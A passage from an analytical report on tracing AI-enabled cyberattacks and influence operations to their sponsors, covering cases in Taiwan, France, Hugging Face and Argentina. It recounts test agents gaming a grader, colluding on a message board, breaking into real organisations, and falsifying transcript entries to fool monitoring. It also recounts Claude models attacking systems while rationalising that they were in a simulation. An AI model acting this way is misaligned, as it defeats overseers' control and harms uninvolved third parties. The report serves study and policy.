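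An account found in the logs also may not lead to a person. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a trade in anonymised access to commercial models, so the customer in the log may be a middleman. Each company can see only the activity on its own models. The same edition describes an attack program that Google was highly confident someone had made with AI, because the code was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. Google did not believe that its own model, Gemini, was involved, so several other companies would have to search their records to narrow down which model was.

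Leaked records of AI conversations can also help investigators. The security company Trend Micro studied leaked conversations between a hacking group and its AI agent, which showed the group breaking into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The details matched a news report about an AI-assisted attack, and technical indicators from a later, fuller report confirmed that the conversations and both reports concerned the same group. Without the conversations, investigators would have had to make that link from whatever the intruders left on the victims' machines.

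AI companies are also starting to cluster malicious activity themselves. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, links 37 group labels to the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

### The Taiwan intrusion

If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, there are no provider logs. Attackers may have done this in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security company Dream discovered the operation when it found an online archive of 1,395 files that the agents had produced. According to Dream's findings, as summarised in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026), the attackers launched 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with as many as eight agents working at once. They compromised 85 accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records, and moved on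 to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

The attackers used OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source programs that give a model tools and let it work through a long task. Dream says they combined these with publicly available models but has not named the models. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that there were eight open-source models, but it also quotes Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, who points out that the number eight in Dream's report refers to agents. The models' identity matters for tracing because OpenClaw and Hermes can also work with commercial models. If the attackers used one, the company that runs it may have a complete record of the attack and not know to look for it.

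Dream attributed the operation to a Chinese-language operator, largely on linguistic evidence, but did not name a group or a state. The operators' notes were in simplified characters, which mainland China and Singapore use, and the stolen data was in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses. Hogue-Spears notes that only the notes are evidence about the attacker, because Taiwanese government files would be in traditional characters whoever stole them. He thinks the evidence supports an operator who writes in the mainland style and whose targets fit China's priorities, but does not establish that the Chinese state directed the attack.

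The Taiwanese government may know more. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that, according to the digital ministry, the attacks showed clear signs of an "overseas source" and combined manual hacking with AI agents. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry had determined where the attacks came from but did not disclose the source. Taiwan is usually willing to name a suspect. In January its National Security Bureau accused China of an average of 2.63 million cyberattacks a day. Perhaps the evidence in this case was too thin to publish, or officials had other reasons for keeping quiet. Either way, an attacker watching from outside would have seen no penalty.

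Dream had no provider logs, but it could reconstruct the campaign in some detail because the agents had left their entire workspace in the archive. Conventional malware leaves fragments that analysts have to interpret. An agent working on a long task keeps files recording what it has found and what it plans to try next, and these can amount to a diary of the attack. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes another Chinese campaign that came to light in a similar way. In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io, a company that tracks malicious servers, came across an open directory of 2,431 files, including stolen source code and operators' notes in simplified Chinese. Both investigations depended on somebody's carelessness. Like Rid and Buchanan's cases, they leave out careful attackers, so it is hard to say how often investigators will find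 such records.

The case also offers evidence about how much skill an attack now requires. Amir Becker, an executive at Dream, said that an operation like this used to take a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work. Dream sells defences to governments, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but Hogue-Spears agrees that the agents needed nothing new. Every confirmed way in was a familiar kind of weakness. But Dream also wrote that such a system needs careful adjustment to work, and Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a "capable operator" must have been in charge. The skill may now lie mostly in building the system. An investigator who could tell whether the attackers had built their system or copied it would learn something about their resources, but the intrusion might look much the same either way.

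### Russian comments in the code

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes what the company's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) explains that several AI agents worked together in a system the researchers named "exploit_agent". The system watched for security fixes in widely used software, worked out the flaw from each fix, then wrote and launched an attack. Data on one of the attackers' servers suggested they had been targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

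Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because the code contained comments in Russian, but it named no group or government. One comment, in a settings file, was an instruction to enter API keys (codes an AI company issues to customers so it can bill them for each request) there and not in a chat. It sounds like an AI assistant talking to the person it is helping. If so, it shows which language that person was using with the assistant, which is probably better evidence than a comment in code that somebody might have copied. It still doesn't identify the attacker. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and Russian speakers include plenty of ordinary criminals. A model will also write comments in any language its user asks for.

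The keys could be more useful than the comment. The system used both locally hosted models, which leave no provider logs, and frontier models, the most advanced ones, which companies mostly run on their own servers. If investigators recovered a working key, the company that issued it could look up the account and its other activity. When an attack mixes the two kinds of model, investigators may therefore be able to trace only the part that ran on a company's servers.

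Automation also makes the choice of victims less informative about the attacker. If a system attacks whichever websites have not yet installed a fix, the list of victims mostly shows who was slow to install it. The concentration on French websites suggests that somebody chose the targets in this case, but it is not obvious which government, if any, would want to break into entertainment sites.

The attack program is also becoming a weaker clue to the attacker's identity. When few people could exploit a new flaw, the program they used helped to identify them. On 21 October 2026 fixes came out for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI. Investigators also have more cases to work on. Google counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the software's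 maker knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

| Attack | Who might have AI logs | Published evidence about the culprit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilkParasite | Unknown | Older malware, network addresses, victims, working hours | Linked to China, with medium confidence |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | None | Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence |
| Taiwan | Nobody, if the model was on the attackers' machines | Notes in simplified Chinese, choice of targets | Chinese-language operator |
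| French websites | Companies whose models the system used | Russian comments in the code | Russian speakers |

The most confident of these attributions had the least published evidence. Provider logs may be better evidence than anything the other investigators had, or the four companies may have different standards for naming a state. The published material does not show which explanation is right.

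### Does AI help the investigators more?

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI is better at detecting than at deceiving, so defenders would benefit from it more than attackers. This is plausible because detection largely means finding patterns in a lot of data, which machine learning does well. Deception is harder to get right, as the GRU's failed false flag at the Winter Olympics showed.

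Google's May edition describes CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. It contained large amounts of irrelevant code, apparently to make it look harmless. An AI model had written this decoy code and added comments identifying the blocks that were not in use. Claude also made mistakes that hindered GTG-1002. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. But, as with false flags, only the failures become public, and models make fewer mistakes of this kind each year.

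Attacks by AI agents also tend to be noisy. The tools in Google's November report favoured speed over stealth and left many traces, and GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Noise makes an attack easier to notice, but not necessarily easier to trace. Hogue-Spears says the Taiwan intrusion would look like a routine security scan in ordinary logs, but the order in which one account moves between systems stands out. Such a pattern can reveal that an agent is at work, but anyone running the same agent might produce it. Google found intruders using CAIRN and PentAGI, both open-source attack frameworks, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. If several groups use the same framework, investigators can't tell them apart by its traces.

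The invented intrusion case from the first section shows how the two effects might balance. There the expected cost to the attacker was 1.6, with a 0.8 chance that the victim noticed the attack and a 0.5 chance of tracing it. If noisy agents make every attack noticeable and nothing else changes, the expected cost rises to 2. If the chance of tracing also falls to 0.3, the expected cost is only 1.2. With every attack noticed, the defender is better off than before only if the chance of tracing stays above 0.4. Both 2 and 1.2 are far below the attacker's gain of 10, so in this example AI makes little difference to whether the threat deters. It would matter more where the threat was already close to working.

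Investigators also use AI. Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyze data from the GTG-1002 campaign, which probably helped it cover some 30 targets in ten days. Other researchers have tried to automate attribution. AURA, a research system from 2025, searches a database of known groups for cases that resemble an intrusion in techniques, tools, malware and timing. Several language-model agents then propose the most likely group and explain their reasoning. Its developers reported that, in tests on recent campaigns, its answers were consistent and its explanations broadly matched those of experts.

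A test like this has to treat published attributions as correct, so a system that repeated the analysts' mistakes would score well. The system also identifies groups by their past behaviour, and groups such as SilkParasite are changing their tools faster than they used to. A system such as AURA could save analysts a lot of time on groups already in the database. But if an intruder is new or is copying somebody else, the most similar past case could easily be the wrong one.

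## Who is responsible when an autonomous AI agent does the harm?

In the cyberattacks described so far, somebody wanted the attack to happen, and investigators had to find out who. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face without any person telling them to. Hugging Face runs a platform that developers use to share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and were taking a test of their hacking ability. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew who was responsible.

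### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face had an unusually complete record of what the intruder did, with more than 17,000 logged events, and its staff used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of agents, but the company could not tell which model the agents were using. Most of them ran on an unreleased prototype inside OpenAI. Hugging Face had thought somebody might have got round the safeguards on a commercial model, or used an open-weight model that had none.

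The table follows the dates in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise its systems | Does not notice |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert reveals agents misbehaving in a test, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
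| 20 July | Confirms that evidence from the two investigations matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

On 20 July, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's evidence matched on three points. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because it knew the intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up the account on another company's service where the agents stored their files, and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. Any one of these matches might have had another explanation. The hostname alone, for example, could have meant that OpenAI was another victim and the intruder was relaying traffic through its server.

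Detailed evidence about the system had therefore not led Hugging Face to the operator, OpenAI. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible either. It had records of what they had done, but nobody there had connected those records with the break-in. One warning came on 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and decided that they did not need to stop it. Another came on 5 July, when they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, added some restrictions and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response. The alert on 19 July was partly luck, since the activity that triggered it had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

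### What a government might have concluded

Suppose the agents had spent that weekend inside a foreign ministry's computer systems. This is plausible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company's agents have also targeted foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

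The ministry's analysts would have seen an intruder exploit unknown flaws and hide behind other organisations' accounts, so they would have had good reason to suspect a foreign intelligence agency. Suppose they start with a 70% chance that a state was responsible, a 29% chance that criminals were and a 1% chance that a company had lost control of a test. They then notice that the intruder keeps looking for files about AI hacking tests, which a state's hackers would do in 5% of their intrusions, criminals in 1% and runaway test agents in 90%. Multiplying the starting chances by these rates gives relative weights of 3.5, 0.29 and 0.9, so the probability of a state rises to 75% and that of a runaway test to only 19%. These numbers are invented, but real analysts could also see strong evidence for the right answer and still reject it because they had thought it so unlikely at the start.

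The OpenAI hostname might have made things worse, because analysts could have read it as a sign that the United States was behind the attack, or that a third country was trying to frame the United States. But governments rarely respond within a week. The American government took 25 days to blame North Korea for the attack on Sony, which was quick. OpenAI's announcement would probably have come before any retaliation, unless the two countries were already in a crisis.

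Analysts will presumably give more weight to the possibility of an accident from now on. That is sensible, but it also gives a guilty government a new excuse. The government can say that its AI agents escaped from a test, and the victim may find this hard to disprove without seeing the agents' instructions.

### Why the agents did it

The best evidence of motive comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days they analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. There was too much text to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information,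 though METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marked.

Many of the agents had a test problem that, by mistake, had no solution. They found a way to produce the required answer by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automatic grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used a shared message board to look for ways round the grader. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

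Hugging Face had come close to this explanation from its own evidence. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it said the intruder seemed to be after the answers to a cybersecurity test. The intruder also seemed to be avoiding damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had made every potentially destructive request to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. A careful spy might do the same, so a victim could not have concluded from this that nobody had ordered the attack. The transcripts could be used to establish that, but only OpenAI had them.

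Even the transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. With the full set, METR could trace virtually every message on the board to the agent that wrote it. But the agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the findings, notes that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They were trying to deceive the automated grader, but the same forgeries would mislead an investigator relying on provider logs just as badly.

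Knowing the motive doesn't settle who was at fault. OpenAI's report says the prototype was in training when agents already had an unintended message board and access to the internet. If training rewarded them for using these, OpenAI helped create the behaviour as well as failing to contain it. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

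### Claude's test incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew until the review in July.

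The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. This was the reverse of the Hugging Face case, where the victim knew about the attack and the operator did not. Without the review, probably nobody would have investigated.

In the most elaborate incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Claude had not known the company existed when it published the package. Investigators could not have learned anything about a sponsor from the victim's identity, because neither a person nor Claude had chosen the company.

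Anthropic at first blamed mostly the misconfiguration. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence of what the model believed. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, though it found no attempt at concealment. The operator of an AI agent can test a claim about motive unusually well, because it can rerun the agent's decision with one fact changed, which detectives can't do with a human suspect. Outsiders can't run this test unless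 they have access to the model.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity. A government that had noticed such an intrusion in January could have spent seven months investigating the wrong suspects.

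### When a state is responsible

If AI agents from one country damage computers in another, the victim may want to hold the first country's government responsible. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments widely rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army or a ministry, counts as the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that this rule still applies when an AI agent acts autonomously. If a military cyber command deploys the agent, the victim does not have to show that a human approved the particular attack. The state is also responsible when its organs exceed their authority or disobey orders.

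A real incident comes close to testing this question. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An American company had built the model, but a British government body was running it, so the model's actions would probably count as Britain's. Britain would have broken international law only if those actions also violated an obligation to another state, and governments disagree about when an intrusion into foreign computers does so.

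Private companies come under Article 8, which covers people or groups acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contra rebels. The United States had financed, organised and equipped the contras, but the court required effective control of the particular operations in which they had broken the law. OpenAI's tests come nowhere near meeting that standard, since there is no sign that the American government directed them. A Chinese ministry that merely buys data after a contractor has stolen it probably would not have effective control either.

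The victim could instead accuse a government of failing to prevent the harm. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government can break this rule without ordering anything, which makes it the most natural rule for accidents, but the government must have known about the activity. OpenAI did not know that the agents were attacking Hugging Face while the attack was under way, so the American government can hardly have known. The government would find it harder to plead ignorance after a second or third incident at the same company. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. The United Nations' 2015 norms for state behaviour online include a version of it, but those norms are voluntary.

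Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause for autonomous weapons. A state would be responsible for harm that its system caused within the limits the state had authorised, even if no human chose the target. It could avoid responsibility only by showing both that it had kept the system under a high standard of human control and that the system had acted outside its programmed limits. For runaway agents this might be weaker than the present rule, which has no such exception. In practice the exception would rarely apply. Human control is scored from 0 to 1, based partly on how well the state can predict and stop the system. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a system used against purely civilian targets would need a score of 0.98, but the best system considered, a hypothetical one, scored 0.91.

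### Machine, deployer and commander

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, an October 2026 proposal by Malik, Nayak and colleagues, divides attribution into three parts. Technical attribution identifies which state's system carried out the attack, operational attribution identifies who deployed the system, and command attribution establishes who authorised the deployment and what that person knew. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For NotPetya, the proposal treats the technical question as settled by the American indictment of six GRU officers, but no public record shows who authorised malware that could spread beyond Ukraine.

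Under the command question, investigators ask who decided to release the system and whether that person should have foreseen what it would do, rather than who ordered the attack. This works better for autonomous agents, because there may be no order to find, but it is also the hardest part to prove. Malik and colleagues point out that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to convict commanders for negligence. In the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, its appeals judges required information that had put the commander on notice of crimes, and held that knowing of some risk was not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court is broader and covers military commanders who "should have known". But an agent can do its damage in minutes, before producing any information that would alert a commander.

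The Hugging Face case shows both the value of the division and a gap in it. OpenAI established on 20 July that its models had caused the harm, and OpenAI was also the deployer. The remaining dispute is over what its managers should have foreseen, given that agents had already taken over an internal service. However, the technical test identifies which *state* controlled the system, so an accident at a private laboratory fails at the first step, even though somebody deployed the agents and somebody approved the tests.

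Malik and colleagues would also require governments to notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous system that could affect civilian infrastructure. They examined six such committees and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notification today. The notification would create a record before anything went wrong, which would help establish who was responsible, although a foreign victim might never see it.

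### Can punishment deter negligence?

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. It does not need to show that anyone wanted the attack. It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

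OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The parties also differ on who informed whom, a small but relevant fact. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face.

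Punishment can't make a company decide against an accident, but it can make precautions worth paying for. Suppose better isolation of its tests would cost a company $5 million a year and cut the annual chance of a serious incident from 20% to 5%. If the company thinks only about money, it will pay when

$$(0.20 - 0.05) \times q \times F > 5$$

where *F* is the penalty in millions of dollars and *q* is the chance that somebody traces an incident to the company. If tracing is certain, the penalty has to exceed about $33 million. If only one incident in four comes to light, it has to exceed $133 million.

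California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would owe $400,000 in total, about as much as METR estimates it used in computing credits during its six-day investigation. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices, which could cost far more than the fines.

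The larger problem is that investigators often depend on the company's own disclosure. Levi objects that threatening to punish states that lose nuclear material gives them a reason to keep quiet, and the same objection applies to companies here. Suppose a company finds in its own logs an incident that the victim has not noticed. It will expect to lose less by confessing only if the penalty for a confessed incident is smaller than *q* times the penalty for a concealed one, where *q* is the chance that outsiders discover the incident. If *q* is 10%, the penalty for concealment has to be more than ten times the penalty for confession. A regulator could reduce the penalty for incidents that are promptly disclosed, raise the penalty for hiding them, or raise *q* by inspecting the logs itself.

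Companies do have other reasons to be careful. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, almost four months before California sued. It was probably worried about its reputation and about somebody else finding the incidents first, and it may simply have wanted to know. Punishment for negligence should be best at deterring companies like these, which have known addresses, large assets and customers to lose. It will do much less to deter somebody running an open-weight agent from a rented server under a false name.

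### Identifiers for agents

One way to find the operator faster is to give each agent an identifier, somewhat like a car's number plate. Alan Chan and other AI governance researchers proposed such identifiers in 2024. Each of the agent's requests would include the identifier, which would link to a record of which model the agent runs on, who deployed it and perhaps which user it is working for. The record could also list the agent's permissions, any earlier incidents and whom to contact if there is a problem. The public need not see the whole record. For instance, a register could hold the user's name and release it only to a court.

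If OpenAI's agents had carried identifiers, Hugging Face might have known within hours whom to call. But the agents got in partly by using other people's credentials, so their requests appeared to come from Hugging Face's own users. An agent that steals a login would have little reason to attach its real identifier. OpenAI would have needed equipment outside the agents' control to add the identifier to all their traffic, and the agents had already got round its network controls.

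The agents themselves tried this idea on a small scale. Anyone could post to their message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted accidentally impersonating another. An agent then introduced cryptographic signatures, publishing a key and signing its messages so that others could check that the same agent had written them. METR counted 19 agents that published keys that day and 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not who that was, because no trusted authority had checked identities when the keys first appeared. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without verifying it.

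A public register would supply the missing authority, but only for agents whose operators registered them. Anybody can run an open-weight model without registering it, and criminals and spy agencies have strong reasons to do so. Websites could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would make those agents less useful, but an agent can pose as a person using an ordinary browser. Identifiers would therefore mostly help to trace agents whose operators did not intend harm. That would still be useful, because OpenAI meant no harm and took a week to realise that its agents were responsible. Identifiers would also help an innocent company to show that an attack was not its own.

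### Can a threat deter an AI?

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control. They think such an AI is unlikely to share human incentives or to weigh threats as people do. Sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may have little effect on it once it can copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity.

The agents in OpenAI's test responded to a penalty. They expected the grader to disqualify any agent that had seen an answer obtained by cheating, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at such answers. But they put much more effort into fooling the grader than into staying within the rules. Some also took part in experiments that could ruin their own attempts, because the results would help other agents. Threatening to shut down one agent would have little effect on a group that behaves like this.

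Clear information about the rules seems to have worked somewhat better. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An unreleased Claude model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. We can infer little from these results about an AI that has escaped, because the companies could still switch all these models off. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype by 25 July.

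Generous and colleagues, however, imagine an AI that tries to preserve itself. Such an AI would have something to lose, so in principle people could deter it by threatening to delete it if it attacked them. To carry out the threat, they would have to find every copy, which is another attribution problem and possibly a harder one. They would also have to promise to leave the AI alone if it didn't attack, because a threat deters only if restraint brings a better outcome than attack. Most governments would presumably try to delete an escaped AI whatever it did, so it would gain nothing by holding back and might do better to strike first.

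Generous and colleagues recommend monitoring, better secrecy about how defenders detect malicious AI, and teams prepared to respond if an AI escapes. These are mostly forms of denial, so they don't depend on whether punishment deters the AI. Governments can also threaten the developer with lawsuits, but that threat has to change the developer's behavior before the AI escapes. It is weakest for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion has little more reason to be careful if it could owe $1 trillion in damages than if it could owe $100 billion.

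## Can AI-driven influence operations be traced to their sponsor?

An influence operation is an attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its targets may never find out about it, whereas Hugging Face could tell that somebody had broken into its systems. Somebody reading a fake local news page sees only an article and has no reason to ask for an investigation.

The article may also be legal. In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write comments blaming new data centres for families' rising electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* calls this a legitimate debate, and many Americans make the same complaint under their own names. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, clerks and mothers.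 Only the false identities distinguish such comments from ordinary speech, so investigators can learn very little from the opinions expressed.

Suspicion can also fall on real people. Viral posts claimed that strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex had silenced Russian bots supporting Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump's movement and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

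The damage is also hard to measure, because nobody can count changed minds the way a hacked ministry can count its missing files. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a large Russian propaganda network, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, mostly because the first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827. View counts don't show whether the tweets changed anyone's mind. A government that wants to threaten a proportionate penalty therefore has little idea how severe it should be.

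### How far each kind of evidence reaches

In an influence operation, the system consists of the accounts, websites and AI models. Some kinds of evidence identify only the system, while others can identify the operator or the sponsor.

| Evidence | What it can identify | Why it may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Account networks | Accounts that belong to one operation | Almost anybody could have created them |
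| Shared infrastructure | The operation, and sometimes the company running it | One contractor may serve several clients |
| Provider logs | The operator's language, plans and instructions | The user may never mention a client |
| Payments | Whoever paid | The payer may be a middleman |
| Leaked documents | The operator and the sponsor | Somebody may have altered the documents |

An operation in Argentina shows how easily investigators could get the sponsor wrong. Its operators registered Facebook pages on 14 and 15 October 2025 and presented them as Argentinian news outlets. Facebook's data placed some of the pages' managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, and OpenAI found that most of the people writing for the pages used ChatGPT in Russian. An investigator who knew only this might well have blamed the Kremlin. But most of the content defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentina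 had arrested as the alleged leader of a cult. This suggests that the operators were working for a private client.

Companies that sell influence operations make the sponsor harder to trace. OpenAI (2025) described accounts that promoted a news brand called Newstop Africa and also produced advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. It thought this mixture was consistent with a commercial firm running covert operations for hire. As with the Chinese hacking contractors, investigators who identified the firm would still not know who had hired it.

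People who work for an influence operation sometimes don't know who sponsors it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America, who apparently did honest research without knowing of the Russian connection. OpenAI saw links to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, a reported successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not attribute the campaign to a specific group. In a separate Iranian case, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the names of seven fake journalists but could not identify who had created the personas.

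### Text that hides its author

Investigators used to find fake accounts by looking for the same sentence posted hundreds of times, or for mistakes that a native speaker would not make. A language model can write a different comment for every account in fluent English or Spanish and give each account a plausible personality.

Some operators ask for this concealment explicitly. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators, who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, told it to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. The institute's website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", which is what Germans call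 the coalition, so somebody had probably machine-translated the text from Russian. OpenAI could not work out how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

Other operators removed the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT, in one case leaving a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian news site. The supposed author of that operation's articles was Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI could not find his doctorate in Norwegian records, and his photograph was of a law student from St Petersburg. Mistakes like these will probably become rarer, since a model can check text for errors and generate a face that isn't a real person's.

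Audio is changing in the same way. Google found that Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that other researchers call Matryoshka, had combined genuine news videos with what was probably an AI imitation of the reporter's voice. As of May 2026, Google had not seen AI give any influence campaign a breakthrough capability.

By sharing findings, AI companies can learn some things about an influence operation that can't be learned from its text. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), Anthropic's published findings revealed that one actor had run operations on both companies' models.

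### The Reddit experiment

The best-known test of whether people notice AI-written persuasion was run on Reddit users without their consent. Over about four months from November 2024, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, they first used a second model to guess the recipient's age, sex and politics from that person's earlier posts.

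The researchers wrote in a draft paper that no user had raised concerns that AI was writing the comments. Most users learned of the AI comments in April 2025, when the forum's moderators published what the researchers had told them. The researchers also reported in the draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. After an outcry, they decided not to publish the paper.

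The users' silence is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules discourage accusing others of arguing in bad faith. Reddit also said it had detected many of the accounts itself, and it may have relied on account behavior that ordinary readers can't see. Still, the readers of these comments identified neither the system nor the operator, and learned about both only because the operator told the moderators. A government running the same campaign would have less reason to disclose it, since it wouldn't answer to an ethics committee.

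### What a watermark can show

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a scheme in which a secret rule divides the vocabulary anew at each step into "green" and "red" words, and the model favours the green ones. Anyone who has the rule can check a text for the watermark by counting its green words.

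If each division is half green, a 200-word article by a human should have about 100 green words, and fewer than one in 50,000 such articles would have 130 or more by chance. In a 20-word reply, the same proportion is 13 green words, and about 13% of human replies would have at least that many. The test therefore works much better on articles than on the short replies that many influence operations post. An operator can also weaken the pattern by having another model rewrite the text, or avoid it by running an open-weight model with no watermark.

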